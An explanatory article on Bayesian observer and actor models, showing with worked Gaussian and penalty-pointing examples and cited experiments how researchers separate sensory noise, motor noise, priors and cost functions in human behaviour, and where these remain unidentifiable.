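# Telling noise from value in observed behaviour: Bayesian observer and actor models

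## How a Bayesian model divides variable behaviour into noise, belief and value

Bayesian observer and actor models describe mathematically how a person or an animal forms beliefs from uncertain evidence and then acts on them. They are named after Thomas Bayes, whose work laid the ground for a rule on revising beliefs in the light of new evidence. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the models to explain why people act differently when the same circumstances recur, and why, on average, they often miss in a consistent direction.

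Suppose someone in a dim room tosses coins at a mark on the floor 14 feet away, and the coins scatter around 12 feet. It may be impossible to tell from the landings alone how much of this is error and how much is choice, because several causes could produce the same pattern. The thrower may have misjudged the distance, or judged it well and thrown badly. Marks in this room may usually be nearer, and the thrower may rely on that experience when the light is poor. Or coins that run long may roll under a cupboard, so the thrower would rather be short.

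### From the mark to the throw

The models break the toss into a chain of steps. It starts with the stimulus, s, which here is the true distance to the mark. The thrower has no direct access to s, only to a measurement, m: the noisy reading that the senses deliver on that one trial. Sensory noise is the variation in m from trial to trial while s stays fixed, and its standard deviation is σ. The thrower also brings a prior, p(s), a probability distribution that expresses what they believed about the distance before looking. Bayes' rule combines the two:

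p(s | m) ∝ p(m | s) · p(s)

The term p(m | s), read as a function of s, is the likelihood, which measures how well each candidate distance would explain the reading. The result, p(s | m), is the posterior, the thrower's belief after looking.

An observer model ends with an estimate of s. An actor model also describes the throw, so it needs a cost function and motor noise. The cost function, ℓ(r, s), is the penalty the thrower attaches to landing at r when the mark is at s, and it can include effort as well as misses. Many authors write instead about utility or reward, which is cost with the sign reversed. Motor noise is the random difference between the intended action, a, and the performed action, r, so a thrower who knew the distance exactly would still scatter coins. Berniker and Kording (2011) place noise in the motor commands as well as in vision and in proprioception, the sense of where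 one's own limbs are. Some models add computational noise, which arises while the brain combines the evidence.

What should the thrower aim at? Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, write the best action as the one with the lowest expected cost:

a* = arg min over a of ∬ ℓ(r, s) · p(r | a) · p(s | m) dr ds

For each possible aim a, the double integral averages the cost over every place the coin might land and every place the mark might be, and a* is the aim with the smallest average. Noise therefore scatters the coins, and a sensible thrower also takes it into account when choosing where to aim.

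### A worked case

The arithmetic is easiest when every distribution is Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, and the cost is the squared miss, (r − s)². Let the prior have mean μ0 and standard deviation σ0, and let motor noise have standard deviation σr. The expected cost of aiming at a then splits into three terms: the squared distance between a and the posterior mean, the variance of the posterior, and σr². Only the first depends on a, so the best aim is the posterior mean itself. (Ma, Kording and Goldreich (2022), in *Bayesian Models of Perception and Action*, prove the same result for pure estimation by setting the derivative of expected utility to zero.) That mean is a weighted average of the measurement and the prior mean:

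a* = w·m + (1−w)·μ0, with w = σ0² / (σ0² + σ²)

The weight w runs from 0 to 1. It is close to 1 when the senses are sharp compared with the prior, and close to 0 when they are poor. Since m varies around s with variance σ², repeated throws at the same mark have

mean response = w·s + (1−w)·μ0

response variance = w²σ² + σr²

In a numerical example, the thrower expects marks at about 10 feet (μ0 = 10, σ0 = 2), sees them with a noise of 2 feet (σ = 2) and throws with a noise of 1 foot (σr = 1). The weight on what the thrower sees is then one half. For the mark at 14 feet, the mean response is 12 feet and the variance is 0.25 × 4 + 1 = 2. In this model, the coins land two feet short on average because of the prior. Half of their variance comes from noise in seeing the mark and half from noise in throwing.

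Landing two feet short is a mistake for a mark at 14 feet, but the bias that causes it can reduce the average error over all marks. Ignoring motor noise, which adds the same amount to every strategy considered here, a thrower who trusted each measurement would have a mean squared error of 4 at every distance. The Bayesian thrower's error is 5 for a mark at 14 feet (a squared bias of 4 plus a variance of 1) but only 1 for a mark at 10. If distances really do cluster around 10, marks at 14 feet are uncommon, and the Bayesian thrower's average error over all marks is 2. Ma and colleagues show that no other estimate has a lower average squared error than the posterior mean, provided the prior matches the world. When it does not match, the thrower may be biased without having a lower average error.

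This pull towards the middle is common and is usually called central tendency bias. *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (Rescorla, 2024) describes how people underestimate large magnitudes and overestimate small ones, whether they are judging the length of a line, the duration of an interval or a colour. The Bayesian explanation requires the prior to adapt to the range of stimuli a person has recently met. An experiment by Konrad Kording and Daniel Wolpert, which Ma and colleagues recount, tested the weighting directly. People reached for a target without seeing their finger, under a sideways shift that changed from trial to trial and averaged 1 cm. Halfway through the reach they saw a cloud of dots as a clue to the finger's position, and the experimenters varied how reliable that clue was. After training, people combined the clue with what they had learned about the shift in the way the weighted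 average predicts. This is better evidence than a bias alone, because many things can produce a bias but fewer would make it change with the clue's reliability.

It is easy to confuse the thrower's uncertainty with the scatter of the throws. The posterior belongs to the thrower on a single trial, and nobody else can observe it. The response distribution builds up over many trials and anyone can measure it. The two do not even move together, as the worked case shows when σ changes and everything else stays put:

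| Sensory noise σ | Weight w | Mean response to a mark at 14 | Variance of the posterior | Response variance, with motor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 13.2 | 0.8 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 10.8 | 3.2 | 1.64 |

A thrower with very poor eyesight mostly ignores the measurement and aims near 10 every time, so throws become more consistent as eyesight worsens. The first and last throwers have similar scatter, but their mean throws differ.

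Value has hardly appeared so far because the posterior has been Gaussian. If the thrower minimises the squared miss, the best estimate is the mean of the posterior; if the thrower minimises the absolute miss, it is the median; and if only an exact hit counts, it is the mode. These three points coincide for a Gaussian, so all three cost functions predict the same behaviour, and no number of coins would reveal which one the thrower has. When the posterior is skewed, the three points generally differ, so the cost functions predict different behaviour.

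Under other assumptions, motor noise also affects the best aim. Human movements vary more when they are more forceful, so Straub and colleagues use log-normal distributions, whose spread grows in proportion to the magnitude. With squared cost, the best aim is then the posterior median multiplied by exp((σ_post² − 3σr²)/2), where σ_post is the width of the posterior and σr is the width of the motor noise, both on a logarithmic scale. A motor noise of 0.2 lowers the aim by about 6 per cent compared with a steady hand. A thrower who aims this way lands short on purpose because of the noise, so error and choice can be causally linked.

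### The researcher's problem

The thrower uses their own noise, beliefs and costs to choose an action. The researcher faces the inverse problem of inferring the noise, beliefs and costs from the actions. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) sets out who can observe what. The experimenter usually knows everything about the task, while the participant knows only part of it. The experimenter cannot observe the participant's internal states, but both can observe the action. The paper also separates the hidden decision from the action that follows it, because a slip after the decision can make the two differ.

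Since the researcher never sees m, the fit has to average over every measurement the thrower might have had. For parameters θ (here μ0, σ0, σ, σr and whatever the cost function contains), the probability of a response is

p(r | s, θ) = ∫ p(r | a*(m, θ)) · p(m | s) dm

The researcher multiplies this across trials to get the likelihood of the whole data set, then uses Bayes' rule a second time to turn it into a posterior over θ. This takes a lot of computation because each evaluation needs the solution to the thrower's own problem. Straub and colleagues trained a neural network to supply that solution quickly. They checked the method by parameter recovery, which involves simulating an actor with known parameters, fitting the model to the simulated behaviour, and comparing the estimates with the known values.

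Sometimes a model's parameters cannot be recovered from behaviour. A parameter is identifiable if different values of it would produce different distributions of observable behaviour, which depends on the experiment as well as the model. In the coin example, three different throwers could aim at the mark at 14 feet and land at 12 feet on average. One has a prior mean of 10 feet and gives what they see a weight of one half, another has a prior mean of 8 feet and a weight of two thirds, and the third has no useful prior but aims two feet short because of the cupboard. More throws at that mark would not tell them apart, but a second mark at 6 feet would, because the first thrower would average 8 feet, the second about 6.7 and the third 4.

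Even data from several targets cannot determine every parameter. In the Gaussian model, they yield a slope (w), an intercept ((1−w)·μ0) and a variance, three measurable quantities for four unknowns. The researcher can work out w and μ0, but observers with different amounts of sensory and motor noise can behave identically. Straub and colleagues found a similar problem in their simulations, where their fits determined the ratio of prior width to sensory noise but left the size of each uncertain. Fixing the sensory noise at its true value made the prior width much easier to recover. In a real study, this would mean first measuring the person's sensory noise in a separate test.

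Belief and value can be just as hard to separate. Suppose the thrower only has to say whether a mark belongs to the "near" set or the "far" set, and earns U_near or U_far for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The answer with the higher expected reward is "far" whenever

(U_far / U_near) · (p(far) / p(near)) · (p(m | far) / p(m | near)) > 1

Rewards and prior odds affect the choice only through their product. If one person thinks both sets are equally common but gets three times as much for a correct "far", and another has equal rewards but thinks far marks are three times as common, they will give the same answer to any given measurement. Ma and colleagues note that even a difference in the effort of pressing two buttons can act like a prior, so it is safer to estimate the prior from the choices than to assume that it matches the frequencies in the experiment.

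These ambiguities are exact. The rival explanations predict the same data, so more trials of the same kind cannot separate them. A small data set can leave the researcher equally unsure, but in that case more data may help. Straub and colleagues fitted seven cost functions to data from a task in which people held down a button to slide a simulated puck towards a target. For the participant they present, the estimate of the prior mean was very uncertain and the comparison of cost functions was inconclusive, which they attributed to insufficient data from that condition. A simulation can distinguish the two problems. As trials accumulate, the range of plausible parameter values shrinks if the problem was too little data, whereas an exact ambiguity leaves a range of values that fit equally well however many trials are added. Some parameters fall between these cases because they are identifiable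 in theory but trade off so closely that an ordinary experiment barely separates them.

Ostwald and colleagues note that any policy is optimal under some cost function if nothing constrains that function. Showing that a behaviour minimises a cost is therefore informative only if the cost function is restricted, for example by having one free parameter that must fit many conditions at once.

### Choosing between options

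Many decisions are choices among a few options, with no aim to adjust. If the options are sums of money printed on a screen, sensory noise is not much of an explanation for inconsistency, yet people still choose differently on different occasions. The usual device is the softmax choice rule. An option with value V(a) has probability

P(a) = exp(V(a)/T) / Σ_b exp(V(b)/T)

where the sum runs over all the options and T is the temperature. Near zero temperature the person almost always takes the best option. At a very high temperature the choice is close to a lottery with equal odds. (Ma and colleagues write the rule with the inverse temperature, β = 1/T.) With two options only the gap between their values, Δ, matters, and the better one has probability 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T)).

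A value gap of 2 at temperature 1 gives 88 per cent choices of the better option, and so does a gap of 4 at temperature 2. In general, doubling every value along with the temperature has no observable effect, and neither does adding a constant to every value. The doubling creates another exact ambiguity, here between noise and value, because someone who cares twice as much and chooses twice as noisily is indistinguishable from someone who cares less and is steadier. Researchers deal with this by fixing the scale, often by setting the temperature to 1, but that is a convention and not a measurement of how noisy the person is.

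We can still recover the relative sizes of the gaps in value. If a person takes A over B 88 per cent of the time and B over C 73 per cent of the time, the first gap is twice the second, as long as the temperature is the same for both pairs. But if choices become more random from one session to the next, we cannot tell from the rule alone whether the person has become noisier or has stopped caring.

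Economists call the two-option form a logit model, and they use it to infer beliefs as well as values. In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed experiments in which a random device picked one of two bingo cages. People saw a few balls from the chosen cage and, in some of the experiments, had to say which cage it was. The experimenters announced the prior odds and the contents of both cages, which helps with the inverse problem because the correct posterior is known. People won at more than 96 per cent of the best attainable rate, though a significant share gave too much weight either to the sample or to the prior odds.

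Under the softmax rule, mistakes should be common when two options are nearly equal in value and very rare when their values are far apart. With a value gap of 10 and a temperature of 1, the worse option is chosen about once in 22,000 trials. Rats and people make wrong choices on easy trials far more often than that, so these lapses need a separate explanation.

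## Pointing at a target beside a penalty area

Pointing experiments remove some of the ambiguity in the coin toss, because the researcher can pay people according to where their finger lands and can measure their scatter separately. The researcher then has to explain where they aim. Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy reported the first experiment of this kind in 2003.

People had to quickly touch a screen showing a green circle and a red one, which usually overlapped. In *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* (Zhang, Daw and Maloney, 2013), a touch on green earned 100 points, and a touch on red lost 100 or 500, depending on the condition. A touch on the overlap counted as both, and a touch outside the circles earned nothing. Each circle had a radius of about 9 mm, and the centres were 1, 1.5 or 2 radii apart.

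The time limit matters because people can usually point more accurately by slowing down. When they can't slow down, each person's reaches have a roughly fixed scatter, which the experimenters estimate from rapid reaches at a single target. *Motor control is decision-making* (Wolpert and Landy, 2012) explains that they can use this scatter to calculate the chance of each outcome for every possible aim, and so find the aim with the highest expected winnings.

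People moved their aim away from the red circle, and their winnings came to between 92.0 and 106.9 per cent of what the best aim should have earned. Winnings could exceed 100 per cent through luck because the benchmark is an expected value. In a later version of the task, reported in *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood*, adults' aims, measured directly, were also close to the best ones on average. A regression of their actual aims on their own best aims had a slope of 0.97, where a perfect match would give 1. The best aims accounted for only about half the variation in where people aimed, so the agreement was weaker for individuals than on average.

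### The best aim

The calculation is easier in one dimension. Let the target run from 0 to 18 mm and pay 100, let the strip from −18 to 0 cost 500, and let touches scatter around the aim a with standard deviation σ. The expected winnings are

G(a) = 100·P(0 < r < 18) − 500·P(−18 < r < 0)

Suppose the person moves the aim slightly to the right. A few touches now fall off the far edge of the target at 18, and each of these loses 100. A few others cross the border at 0 from penalty to target, and each of these gains 600. At the best aim the two effects balance, so the density of touches at 18 must be six times the density at 0:

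exp(−(18 − a)²/2σ²) = 6·exp(−a²/2σ²)

(This ignores the outer edge of the penalty strip, which is too far away to matter.) Taking logarithms gives

a* = 9 + σ²·ln(6)/18

The centre of the target is at 9 mm, and the second term is the safety margin. A person with σ = 4 mm should aim at 10.6 mm, and a person with σ = 6 mm at 12.6 mm. For any reward R and penalty L, the 6 becomes 1 + L/R. The margin grows with the square of the scatter but only with the logarithm of the penalty, so a small error in the estimated scatter can cause a large error in the inferred penalty.

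Suppose someone with σ = 4 aims at 10.6 mm, as they should, but a researcher wrongly believes that σ is 6. The researcher solves 36·ln(1 + L/100)/18 = 1.6 and mistakenly concludes that the person is reckless, treating the 500-point penalty as if it were about 122 points.

The person can make the same mistake about themselves. Someone whose true scatter is 4 mm but who believes it is 6 will aim at 12.6 mm. A researcher who has measured the scatter correctly, and assumes that the person knows it too, will infer a penalty of about 5,500 points, as though the person dreaded the red strip eleven times more than the payoffs justify. One penalty level cannot separate the misjudgement from the dread, but a second can, if the dread grows in proportion to the penalty:

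| Person (true σ = 4 mm) | Aim when penalty is 500 | Aim when penalty is 100 | Expected winnings when penalty is 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows σ, takes penalty at face value | 10.6 | 9.6 | 94.4 |
| Believes σ is 6, takes penalty at face value | 12.6 | 10.4 | 90.7 |
| Knows σ, feels penalty elevenfold | 12.6 | 11.2 | 90.7 |

The last two people differ by less than a millimetre at the lower penalty, so the experiment would need many touches to tell them apart. Both aim 2 mm too far to the right, yet the last column shows that they still earn 96 per cent of the maximum. Winnings near the maximum are therefore weak evidence that a person has the right beliefs or the right costs.

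### Inferring the cost of a miss

Most movements outside the laboratory have no stated payoffs. Wolpert and Landy point out that whether it is worse to miss twice by 2 cm, or once by 1 cm and once by 3 cm, depends on the cost function. The unequal pair is worse if cost is the square of the error (10 against 8), the two pairs are equally bad if cost is the absolute error, and the equal pair is worse if cost grows with the square root of the error.

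In a 2004 experiment on sensorimotor learning, Kording and Wolpert inferred people's cost function by controlling their errors. People pointed at a target while a computer displaced the visible result by random amounts from a skewed distribution. The distribution combined frequent small displacements in one direction with rare large ones in the other, and its average was zero. Without the skew, the cost functions would be as hard to tell apart as they were in the Gaussian coin toss.

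Suppose the result appears 1 cm to the left of the finger on 80 per cent of trials and 4 cm to the right on the other 20 per cent. Ignoring the person's own noise, someone who minimises squared error should point straight at the target. Someone who minimises absolute error should point 1 cm to the right, so that the common outcome lands on target and the rare one misses by 5 cm. Someone who minimises error raised to the power 1.7 should point about 0.4 cm to the right. Kording and Wolpert varied the skew and looked for the cost function whose best shifts matched people's actual shifts.

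For small errors, the inferred cost rose roughly with the square of the error, and for larger errors it rose less steeply. With such a cost function, a rare large miss shifts a person's aim less than it would under squared cost. Two formulas described the data well: a power of the error, with an exponent of 1.67, and an inverted Gaussian (an upside-down bell curve), with a width of 2.03 cm. The two differ greatly for large misses, because the inverted Gaussian levels off, making all of them equally bad.

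Kording and Wolpert's errors went up to only about 3 cm, where the formulas hardly differ. A 3 cm miss counts 6.3 times as much as a 1 cm miss under the power function and 5.8 times as much under the inverted Gaussian. A 10 cm miss counts 47 times as much as a 1 cm miss under the first and 9 times as much under the second. In *Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks with Different Noise*, Sensinger, Aleman-Zapata and Englehart (2015) therefore used the same method on a much noisier task. Twenty-four people followed a moving line with a cursor they steered by tensing their forearm muscles, while electrodes on the skin picked up the signal. Even without the added skew, their median error was around 1 cm, compared with 0.025 cm in the earlier experiment.

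The exponent was 1.69, almost the same as before. The inverted Gaussian also fitted, but only when its width was increased to 17.3 cm, which was too wide for it to level off within the range of errors people made. Sensinger and colleagues prefer the power function because its one parameter carried over between the tasks. These results are a good reason to doubt that people stop caring about misses beyond a few centimetres. They are weaker evidence for a single fixed loss function, because a power function has no length scale, so people who judged each miss relative to the usual misses in the task would show the same exponent in both experiments. Sensinger and colleagues think that people do rescale the loss this way.

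Cashaback and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning*, found that people compensate differently for the same skewed errors depending on whether the feedback shows how far they missed or only whether they succeeded.

The method also assumes that people have learned the error distribution correctly. In the example above, someone who minimises squared error might believe that the rare displacement happens on 12 per cent of trials when the true figure is 20. They would then think the average displacement is 0.4 cm to the left and point 0.4 cm to the right, just like a well-informed person with an exponent of 1.7. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to find out separately what people believe about the errors.

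### Whether people know their own scatter

The penalty experiments depend on a similar assumption, that people know their own motor noise. Zhang and colleagues showed that people's winnings are weak evidence of whether they do. They simulated a person whose touches follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 4.05 mm, but who believes they fall evenly inside a circle and never outside it. Despite this badly mistaken belief, in the conditions of the 2003 experiment the simulated person aims within a millimetre of the best point on average and earns 97.0 per cent of the maximum.

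Their own experiment used judgements that a wrong belief would visibly change. Eighteen people first practised hitting targets under a time limit. They then saw a series of pairs, each a rectangle and a circle, and chose the shape they thought would be easier to hit, knowing that they would later attempt a few of their choices for money. The experimenters adjusted the circle until a person had no preference, which showed which circle that person considered as easy to hit as a given rectangle. Both shapes paid the same, so costs and rewards could not affect the choice. A tendency to exaggerate or play down probabilities could not affect it either, as long as the tendency kept the probabilities in the same order.

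All eighteen participants' touches scattered more vertically than horizontally, typically by a factor of 1.44, so a tall rectangle was easier to hit than a wide one of the same size. Eight participants seemed to ignore their scatter and chose whichever shape had the larger area. The other ten chose as if they had a Gaussian distribution in mind, mostly with about the right overall variance, but all of them underestimated how elongated their scatter was. For eight of these ten, the distribution implied by their choices was indistinguishable from a round one.

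The same mistake turned up in actual reaches, even though the system that plans a reach might have better information than people have when they judge shapes by eye. In *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty*, Hudson, Tassinari and Landy (2010) made people's scatter wider from side to side. Halfway through some reaches, a large pattern on the screen drifted left or right, triggering a reflex that pulled the hand the same way too late for the person to correct. Since the best safety margin grows with σ², people should have kept further away from a penalty circle beside the target than from one above or below it, but their margins were about the same in all four positions. Wolpert and Landy note that this behaviour would have been close to optimal if the extra noise had been equal in every direction. People had apparently learned how much their reaches scattered, but not that the scatter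 was wider from side to side.

### Gambles with the hand and gambles with money

Pointing at a target beside a penalty area is a gamble whose odds depend on how accurately the person moves. Shih-Wei Wu, Mauricio Delgado and Laurence Maloney (2009) compared such gambles with equivalent lotteries for money, and Wolpert and Landy report that people took more risk in the motor version. People underweighted small probabilities and overweighted large ones in the motor task, the opposite of what they tend to do in lotteries.

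Overconfidence about the hand cannot fully explain this. People who only underestimated their own scatter, σ, would overrate every chance of hitting a target, including the small ones, but these people underrated the small ones. Whether the rest comes from misjudging the odds or from a taste for risk is harder to decide, because people are not shown the odds of a reach.

People could discount rare outcomes when they move and still do as well as they did in the 2003 experiment, because the resulting loss can be small. In the one-dimensional example, a person with σ = 4 who gave the penalty half its proper weight would aim at 10.1 mm instead of 10.6 mm and lose about a quarter of one per cent of the winnings. Underweighting rare events is also the kind of mistaken belief that could make squared error look like a gentler cost function in Kording and Wolpert's task.

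Other tasks show larger failures. Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, cite shortfalls in pointing tasks with markedly lopsided payoffs around the target and in whole-body movements. In *Very Slow Search and Reach*, eight people searched several positions for a target while already moving their hand, and six moved markedly more slowly before finding it than they had in training. Some shortfalls may reflect effort, since *Decision making in slow and rapid reaching* reports that people will give up some success to avoid it.

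Practice does not reliably help. The people Zhang and colleagues tested had trained extensively on the movements they misjudged. Wu, Dal Martello and Maloney (2009), in *Sub-Optimal Allocation of Time in Sequential Movements*, gave five people a fixed time to hit two targets in a row. According to Wolpert and Landy, people spent too long on the first target even when the second was worth far more, and training did little to change this. Yet Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007) found that 13 of 16 people traded speed against accuracy in a way indistinguishable from the optimum when there was a single target whose value shrank over time.

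The benchmark used to judge performance may explain part of the trouble with two targets. *Planning multiple movements within a fixed time limit* (Zhang, Wu and Maloney, 2010) found that movements made under an imposed time limit were less accurate than movements with the same timing when people had chosen that timing freely. The difference reduced expected winnings by about 17 per cent. A researcher who measures scatter under one set of conditions and computes the best strategy for another can therefore mistake extra noise for a bad decision, or the reverse.

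Schach and colleagues change the yardstick in a different way, by counting the cost of thinking. In their model a person starts from a habitual distribution of aims, p0(a), and moves away from it only as far as their capacity to process information allows. The best strategy under this limit is a softmax rule weighted by habit,

p(a | w) ∝ p0(a)·exp(β·V(w, a))

where w is the target on that trial, V is the expected payoff of aiming at a, and β rises with the information the person can process. Ten people pointed at one of four overlapping targets, with more or less time to react. Their endpoints were generally less precise when they had less time to plan, and their performance was close to the best possible for the information they used. In this account some of the scatter on the screen comes from unfinished planning, and a researcher who attributes all of it to the hand will overestimate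 motor noise.

The payoffs may also alter the noise. Roth (2024), in *Punishment leads to greater sensorimotor learning but less movement variability*, found that people's movements varied less with punishment feedback than with reward feedback, and again in a second experiment with 34 people who had no adaptation to learn. An experimenter who measures scatter without a penalty, and assumes it stays the same with one, could therefore misjudge how people value the penalty. Suppose the red strip reduces a person's scatter from 4 mm to 3.6 mm, and the person correctly narrows the safety margin to match. A researcher still using 4 mm would conclude that the person treated the 500-point penalty as if it were about 327 points. Measuring the scatter again with the penalty on the screen would avoid this error.

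## Reproducing a time interval: noise in the senses or in the hand

When someone points at a bright circle, researchers can attribute most of the scatter to the hand, because the circle is easy to see. The source of the scatter is harder to identify when someone reproduces a time interval. People are imprecise both at judging the duration and at then producing it, and the researcher sees only when they press the key.

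Mehrdad Jazayeri and Michael Shadlen published an experiment of this kind in 2010. Six people saw two flashes, then tried to press a key so that the delay after the second flash matched the time between the flashes. The experimenters drew the intervals evenly from one of three overlapping ranges: 494 to 847 milliseconds, 671 to 1,023, or 847 to 1,200. Each person practised with a range, usually for about 500 trials, before the test sessions.

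All participants' responses were biased towards the middle of the current range. They therefore reproduced an 847-millisecond interval as shorter, on average, when it was the longest in its range than when it was the shortest. This bias was stronger in the ranges with longer intervals.

Both results fit the Bayesian account of central tendency bias, with the range as the prior. The noise in people's timing grows roughly in proportion to the interval, so a long interval gives a less reliable measurement and the person should rely more on the prior. Jazayeri and Shadlen's model had only two free parameters, one for the noise in measuring an interval and one for the noise in producing it. When they fitted it to the short and long ranges alone, it also predicted the responses in the intermediate range. Consistent with this account, *Sensory reliability takes priority over the central tendency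 effect* reports a stronger central tendency bias for vision in timing tasks and for hearing in spatial tasks, the less reliable sense in each case.

The experiment also seemed to show which cost function people use. Suppose the range ends at 847 milliseconds and a person with a sensory noise of 90 milliseconds measures 900. Their posterior is a bell curve cut off at 847. Its mode is 847 but its mean is about 790, so someone who wants to match the interval exactly should respond later than someone who minimises squared error. People's responses matched the mean better. Jazayeri and Shadlen had to look at bias and variance together to tell, because the biases alone were compatible with either.

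This inference requires the person's prior to have a sharp edge too. Acerbi, Wolpert and Vijayakumar (2012), in *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing*, used a similar task in which people held down a mouse button to reproduce the delay between a click and a flash. When the intervals were spread evenly over a range, nine people out of ten responded as though they had learned a bell curve with the same mean and variance as those intervals. With a bell-shaped prior, as in the coin toss, the responses carry little information about the cost function.

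### Two people with identical responses

The Gaussian model of the coin toss shows how hard it is to separate sensory noise from motor noise. Suppose time is measured in units of 50 milliseconds, and a steady-handed person has a prior of width σ0 = 2, sensory noise σ = 2 and motor noise σr = 1. An unsteady person has sharper senses and expects a narrower range of intervals, with σ0 = 1, σ = 1 and σr² = 1.75. Both give their measurement a weight of one half. The variance of their responses is 0.25 × 4 + 1 = 2 for the steady-handed person and 0.25 × 1 + 1.75 = 2 for the unsteady person. If their priors have the same mean, their responses to any given interval follow the same distribution.

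A researcher could choose between the competing explanations by assuming that people have learned the true spread of the intervals. But researchers often run these experiments to find out what people have learned.

It helps to rewrite the variance. The formula for w makes the sensory variance σ² equal to σ0²(1−w)/w. Putting this into w²σ² + σr² gives

response variance = w(1−w)σ0² + σr²

The slope of the responses gives w, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, σ0 and σr. The researcher can get a second equation by making the flashes harder to time, perhaps by fading them in. Suppose this lowers the slope to 0.2. The steady-handed person's variance is then 0.16 × 4 + 1 = 1.64, and the unsteady person's is 0.16 × 1 + 1.75 = 1.91. Dividing the drop in variance by the drop in w(1−w) gives σ0², which is 0.36/0.09 = 4 for the steady-handed person and 0.09/0.09 = 1 for the unsteady one.

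The gap between 1.64 and 1.91 is small, so a researcher needs about 350 blurred trials before it is twice the standard error of the measured variance. A researcher who knew how much noise the blur added could tell the two people apart without the response variances, because the steady-handed person's sensory variance has to rise by 12 to bring the slope down to 0.2, and the unsteady person's by only 3.

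The variance test fails if w(1−w) is the same at both levels of blur. Even a large change in slope, from 0.8 to 0.2, leaves w(1−w) at 0.16, so if two people's variances match before the blur, they will also match after it.

Changing the prior avoids this problem. If the experimenter halves the spread of the intervals around the same average, and both people's priors narrow in proportion, both slopes again fall to 0.2. This time σ has stayed the same, so the variance is 0.04σ² + σr² and the two people are further apart:

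| Person | σ0 | σ | σr² | Variance in original task (slope 0.5) | Variance with blurred flashes (slope 0.2) | Variance with half the spread (slope 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady-handed | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.64 | 1.16 |
| Unsteady | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 1.91 | 1.79 |

The drawback is that people have to learn the new range, which can take hundreds of trials.

Blurring doesn't require people to learn a new range, but they do have to know how much worse their measurements have become. *Are we really Bayesian?* gives some reason to doubt that they do. It reports suboptimal transfer of knowledge, and describes behaviour that gives more weight to reliable information, as Bayes' rule requires, but is still not optimal. Even a small shortfall in adjusting the weight can ruin the researcher's calculation. If the steady-handed person lowered the weight only to 0.25 when the optimal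 weight after the blur was 0.2, their variance would be 0.0625 × 16 + 1 = 2, the same as before the blur. The researcher would then compute a prior of zero width.

### Noise in between

The noise discussed so far arises in the senses or the hand. Remington, Parks and Jazayeri (2018), in *Late Bayesian inference in mental transformations*, looked for noise that arises between the two. Eleven people saw two flashes 600 to 1,000 milliseconds apart. In one condition they reproduced the interval, and in the other they produced one 50 per cent longer.

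If the mental multiplication were noiseless, the biases and the spread of the responses would each grow by half. Both grew more than that, with a median bias across people of 113 milliseconds instead of the expected 79, and a median standard deviation of 114 milliseconds instead of the expected 98.

The larger increase in bias suggests when the extra noise entered. Noise that enters before the person consults the prior mainly increases the bias, because it makes sense to rely more on the prior. Noise that enters afterwards mainly increases the variance. When Remington and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to each condition, the noise before the estimate rose from 11 to 17 per cent of the interval. The flashes were the same in both conditions, so people's eyes had probably not become less reliable. The extra noise came from the multiplication, and people compensated for it as they would for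 a poor measurement.

A researcher who fitted only the harder condition and called all the noise before the estimate "sensory" would have attributed an error in mental arithmetic to vision. Comparing the harder condition with the easier one avoids this mistake.

### Checking an experiment before running it

The confusion of sensory with motor noise is one case of a wider problem. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, start from the quantity that a Bayesian observer minimises. For a measurement m and a candidate estimate ŝ, it is

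∫ p(m | s) · p(s) · ℓ(ŝ, s) ds

The likelihood, the prior and the cost are multiplied together inside the integral, so multiplying the prior by any positive function of s and dividing the cost by the same function leaves every estimate unchanged. This extends the trade-off between prior odds and rewards in the near-and-far task to a continuous scale, and the likelihood can be traded off too.

Researchers can avoid this problem only by restricting the parts of the model. They might derive the likelihood from a theory of sensory noise, assume that people adopt the cost function set by the experiment's rewards, or measure one part in a separate task. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar wanted to know before running an experiment which restrictions would be enough.

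They start with a reference observer whose parameters, θ*, they choose themselves. They then ask how well some other set of parameters, θ, would explain data from that observer. With N trials, and each stimulus s_i appearing on a fraction P_i of them, the average log-likelihood of θ falls below that of θ* by

N · Σ P_i · D_KL( p(r | s_i, θ*) ‖ p(r | s_i, θ) )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. If the sum is zero for some θ other than θ*, no number of trials of that experiment can distinguish the two, but if it is small and positive, more trials can. By sampling many values of θ, they could map the observers that an experiment would fail to distinguish from the true one.

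They applied this method to a version of Jazayeri and Shadlen's task with two ranges, 494 to 847 and 847 to 1,200 milliseconds. The reference observer had a sensory noise of about 10 per cent and a motor noise of about 7 per cent. The aim was to recover the observer's prior, and four designs competed:

| Design | Chance of recovering the prior most accurately (short range) |
|---|---|
| Two ranges, 500 trials each | 6% |
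| One range, 1,000 trials | 13% |
| Two ranges, with feedback that encourages exact hits | 2% |
| Two ranges, with motor noise already known | 79% |

In the basic two-range design, the inferred priors tended to be much too narrow, for the same reason that the steady-handed and unsteady people are indistinguishable. A fit can underestimate sensory noise and make up the missing variance with motor noise. It then has to narrow the prior as well to keep the weight w at its observed value. Straub and colleagues found the same trade-off in their simulations.

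In the Gaussian example, a researcher who knows that the motor noise variance σr² is 1 can calculate the prior variance from the original task alone, as (2 − 1)/0.25 = 4. The simulation assumes that the motor noise is known. An experimenter would have to measure it in another task and hope that it carried over, which it did not always do in the pointing experiments.

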